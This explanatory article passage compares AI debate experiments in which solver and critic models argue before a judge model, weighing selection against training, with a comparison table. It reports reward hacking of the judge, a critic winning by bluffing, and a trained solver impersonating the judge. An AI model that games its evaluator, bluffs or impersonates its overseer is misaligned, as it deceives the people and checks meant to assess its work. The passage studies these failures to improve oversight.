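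Arcadia Alignment's results raise a different doubt, about whether the critic needs training at all. The group simulated training by selecting among the models' outputs instead of changing the models. For each question, it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then calculated what would happen if the solver made, for example, ten attempts and kept the one the judge liked best, and the critic did the same with its critiques.

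Selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made programming answers less accurate, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critic's most damaging attack instead of an ordinary one made essentially no further difference to the solver's accuracy, but Arcadia Alignment calls the evidence inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter. The critic's skill mattered on some programming questions, where a stronger critic could work out a counterexample that a weaker one couldn't.

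Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite. They consider it essential to train both the solver and the critic, because in their early runs a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

| | Competition mathematics | MATH problems | Code, puzzles and Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasons first | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, which answers in one word |
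| How the debaters improved | Training | Training | Selection among many attempts |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (word fragments) | One to three paragraphs |
| Main result | Accuracy peaked higher and stayed there | Accuracy rose, but the critic hacked the judge | A critic helped, but optimising it added little |

The word limit and the difficulty of the problems are two likely reasons why the critic did less harm in the first experiment than in the second. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this led the other team to handicap it by restricting how long it could reason. When most solutions are right, a critic that has to win has few real errors to find, so bluffing becomes its main way to earn a reward. The judges also differed, and the Gemini judge could often work out the answer itself,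 which gave it some protection against bluffs.

Selection and training also find different tricks. Selection can only pick from what the model would already write, one question at a time, whereas training can turn a rare habit into one the model uses everywhere, as happened when the solver impersonated the judge. An ordinary critic might be enough against the best of ten attempts by an untrained solver, but not against a solver that has spent thousands of debates learning what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect habits that carry over between questions. Its main analysis also covered only 28 questions. To save money, it turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge good reason to distrust them.

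### Tasks without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could measure accuracy, but they want to use debate on tasks where nobody can measure it, and the results may not carry over. A judge that doubts a critic's algebra can redo it, as the judge did with the three positive numbers. If the solver recommends a research plan and the critic calls it short-sighted, the judge has no calculation to redo, and a confident tone may influence its decision more.

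Developers would also find it harder to set up the debate on a task with no known answers. Kenton and colleagues learned that the critic needed a word limit because they saw accuracy collapse without one. If they hadn't known the answers, they would have seen a critic that won nearly every debate, which could equally mean that the solver's work was poor. They would also have had no accuracy figures to help them choose between a word limit of 150 and one of 1,500.

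Mathematics may make debate look worse than it is in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Exposing a false step therefore didn't show that the answer was wrong, and the judge often had to solve the problem itself. That is much harder than checking one step, which is all a judge has to do in the theory of debate. Debates could be easier to judge on a task that rewards sound reasoning, provided the people who set the task can say what counts as a flaw.

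For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a smaller model with a smaller judge, and treating the answers of a more powerful model that takes no part in the training as correct. This would expose tricks that fool only the smaller judge, but a trick that fools both would still be mistaken for progress.
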